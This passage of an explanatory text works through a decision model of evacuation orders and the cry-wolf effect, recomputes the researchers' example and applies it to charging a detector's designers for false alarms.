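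In the researchers' worked example, a threat exists in one of every 2,000 cases and would cause $1.5 million of harm, which leaving avoids 99% of the time. Leaving costs the evacuee $200 and the authority $100, and each order costs the authority another $20. The researchers say that a signal with 70% or 90% accuracy leads to full obedience, while one with 80% accuracy leads to a cry-wolf effect.

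The claim about 80% accuracy doesn't follow from these numbers. Even if an order carried no information, leaving would cost $200 and avoid about $742 of expected harm, so the evacuee should always obey. The effect does appear if leaving costs $1,500, and the next table applies the model's formulas to that case.

| Signal accuracy | Authority's cost per order | When the authority gives the order | How often the evacuee obeys |
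|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $20 | After every threat signal and 28% of all-clears | 23% |
| 80% | Just over $86 | Only after a threat signal | Always |
| Just over 86% | $20 | Only after a threat signal | Always |

A detector's designer is in a similar position to the authority if they would be held responsible for a miss while operators and airlines bear the burden of false alarms. The organisation could charge the designer's department for every alarm and give the money to the departments that deal with the alarms, so the money would stay within the organisation instead of being wasted. Like t, the charge would have an upper limit. In the example with 80% accuracy, the authority would stop ordering evacuations even after a threat signal if each order cost it more than about $2,870.
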